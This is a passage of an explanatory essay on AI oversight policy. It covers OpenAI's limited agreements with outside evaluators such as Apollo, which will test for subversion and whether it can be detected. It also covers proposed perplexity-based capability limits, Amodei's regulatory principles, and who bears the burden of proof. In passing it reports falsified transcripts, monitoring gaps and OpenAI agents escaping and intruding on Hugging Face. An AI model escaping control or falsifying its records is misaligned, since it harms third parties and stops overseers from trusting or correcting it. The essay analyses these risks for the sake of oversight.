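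| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The four evaluators cannot read OpenAI's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they may talk to. None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, though thezvi considers this an evaluator's primary job. Knowing that a company has good monitors is of limited use without knowing whether it runs them on all the activity it said it would. OpenAI admitted after July that its monitoring had left gaps.

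Apollo will assess four possible sub-claims of a safety case: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The value of the evidence for the third depends largely on the fourth, so Apollo's findings on detection will matter even if it finds no subversion.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Under these terms, OpenAI would find it hard to suppress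 a conclusion but easier to withhold the evidence readers would need to judge it.

Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had seen outside evaluators negotiate with the company for small improvements in access. Altman had already promised much more, so Balesni asked his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" According to thezvi, Balesni and two others consider the agreements a retreat from that promise. The three may not be neutral, since OpenAI had recently fired them, ostensibly over how they shared information with outside safety collaborators. But they had worked closely on METR's investigation and know what such reviews require.

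ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and links them to its commitment to independent assessments under a White House accord. Even limited reviews have already produced evidence that a company alone might not have published, such as the falsified transcripts and monitoring gaps that METR and Redwood found at OpenAI.

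### Limits on how capable models may become

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligent AI may become relative to people. They want AI to increase people's power over their own lives, and they give this as the reason both to keep building it and to limit it. According to passages in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, they hold that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it was vastly beyond human understanding.

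They propose that the limits should be able to rise as people gain confidence in safety techniques and as human abilities grow, and that a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before its models pass each threshold. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that for the first threshold they would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Infocom, a Greek technology publication, links this choice to OpenAI's finding that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. Altman also expects monitorability and alignment to be the limiting factors for progress in the near term.

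A test of monitorability could be demanding if it were set in advance. It might, for example, require a new model's reasoning to be at least as revealing as the previous model's, a requirement GPT-6 Astra would have failed. The test could instead allow a developer to make up for less revealing reasoning with other kinds of monitoring, but then whoever sets it would have to decide how well activation probes must work before they can replace written reasoning.

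OpenAI wants to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations to locate the thresholds. It calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ. In his November essay, Pachocki argued that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. A developer can also measure perplexity before giving a model tools or letting employees use it.

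The usual alternative is to limit the computing power used in training. In a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026), a METR employee, speaking personally, considers perplexity a much better basis for a limit. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, so a developer's models could keep improving under a fixed limit on computing power. A perplexity limit would count improvement in pretraining however the developer achieved it.

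Perplexity has serious weaknesses, and Pachocki concedes several of them. Developers use different training data and evaluation texts. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. No table shows which tasks a model can do at a given perplexity score, and nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach.

Scores also depend on how a developer divides text into tokens. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a document, with a total −log *p* of 800. If one developer divides the document into 1,000 tokens, its model's log-perplexity is 800/1,000 = 0.80. If the other uses longer tokens and divides it into 800, its model's log-perplexity is 800/800 = 1.00. A limit at 0.90 would stop the first developer but not the second, although their models predict the document equally well. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would remove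 this difference, but developers would still need a common text that none of them had trained on.

The larger problem is that reinforcement learning can improve a model without changing its base model's perplexity. thezvi points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI developed reasoning models in that time, and nearly all its progress came from work done after pretraining. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed most of that progress. The figures for 2026 show much faster improvement in pretraining, but a limit would still give developers a reason to put more effort into whatever it did not count.

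Thresholds also need a margin for unexpected abilities. According to The Free Press Journal, Pachocki says that OpenAI had given its models open mathematics problems for over a year, and that answers began arriving one after another once it moved to a model at about 0.76. He thinks research on pretraining itself could see a similar burst as soon as 2027, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring will speed up enough to match it. If a developer learns which abilities come with a score only after reaching it, it has to set the limit well before the score at which it expects trouble.

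Pachocki says developers should reach a milestone before they cross the first limit, and gives a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as an example. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters noted that he did not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. Altman and Brockman did not give these details a week later. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that they also did not say where the first limit should be or what would happen to a company that broke it. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published scores because the scores come from its private code.

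Dario Amodei had published his own proposals a few hours earlier. He wants a law under which public agencies or licensed organisations would test models and could block their training or deployment. Altman and Brockman rely instead on standards that companies agree among themselves. La Notizia's *Superintelligenza, OpenAI chiede limiti alle capacità dell'IA* lists Amodei's five principles: mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, outside evaluators inside the laboratories, limits on AI that improves itself, and rules on the pace of development.

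Amodei would also make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor, to reduce the risk that a misaligned model passes on its faults. But Apollo's assessment of OpenAI will take four months, and a review of that length would be unfinished even after 90 days. A fixed wait is easy to enforce, but regulators would still need to specify what a developer had to show by the end of it.

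The two plans could work together, because a law could use a common measure to decide which models need review. Amodei welcomed OpenAI's perplexity figures as a step towards such a measure. thezvi notes that Anthropic prefers tests of capability but has not named a specific alternative.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is unclear, a developer has to wait if it must show that its model is safe, but can go ahead if its critics must show that the model is dangerous. Altman and Brockman's second principle puts the burden of proof on the developer. Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, thinks OpenAI's approach to training does the opposite, because it assumes that reinforcement learning must happen and that the company will try to minimise incidents. He thinks OpenAI should train this way only if it can guarantee that its models will not interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure.

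No developer can guarantee safety, so the question is how much doubt is acceptable. Suppose a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as a delay, and waiting would remove the risk. Going ahead is then reasonable only if the probability of catastrophe is below 0.1%. In the earlier example with five necessary sub-claims, the developer has 77% confidence in its argument, which leaves a 23% chance that the argument is wrong somewhere. The chance of catastrophe is lower than that, because a system may be safe even if the argument for it is flawed. If a flawed argument leads to catastrophe 1% of the time, the risk is 0.23%, and the developer should wait. If the figure is 0.1%, the risk falls to 0.023%, and the developer may proceed.

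The decision therefore depends on a number that nobody can measure well, so it matters whether the developer has to defend its estimate of 0.1% or the critics have to defend theirs of 1%. The developer is in a much better position to estimate the number, since critics usually don't have access to its evidence. That is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the developer.

The two kinds of error also harm different people. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it bore much of the loss itself because it gave up a release. When OpenAI's agents escaped in July, Hugging Face suffered the intrusion. thezvi argues that some expected damage would be acceptable if OpenAI could easily pay for it and did, but that unbounded damage is very different. A company that decides alone will tend to give too much weight to the losses from delay and too little to harm that it could never compensate.

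A public regulator may instead lean toward caution, because people will blame it more readily for a disaster it allowed than for a medicine that arrived late. The burden of proof should therefore depend on whether people can undo a mistake. A company can withdraw a chatbot that flatters its users, so the company's own tests and close observation after release may be enough. It cannot recall a model that has copied itself onto other computers, or easily repair a series of successors that a misaligned model helped to design. Before taking those risks, the company should have to convince people who have no financial stake in the decision.
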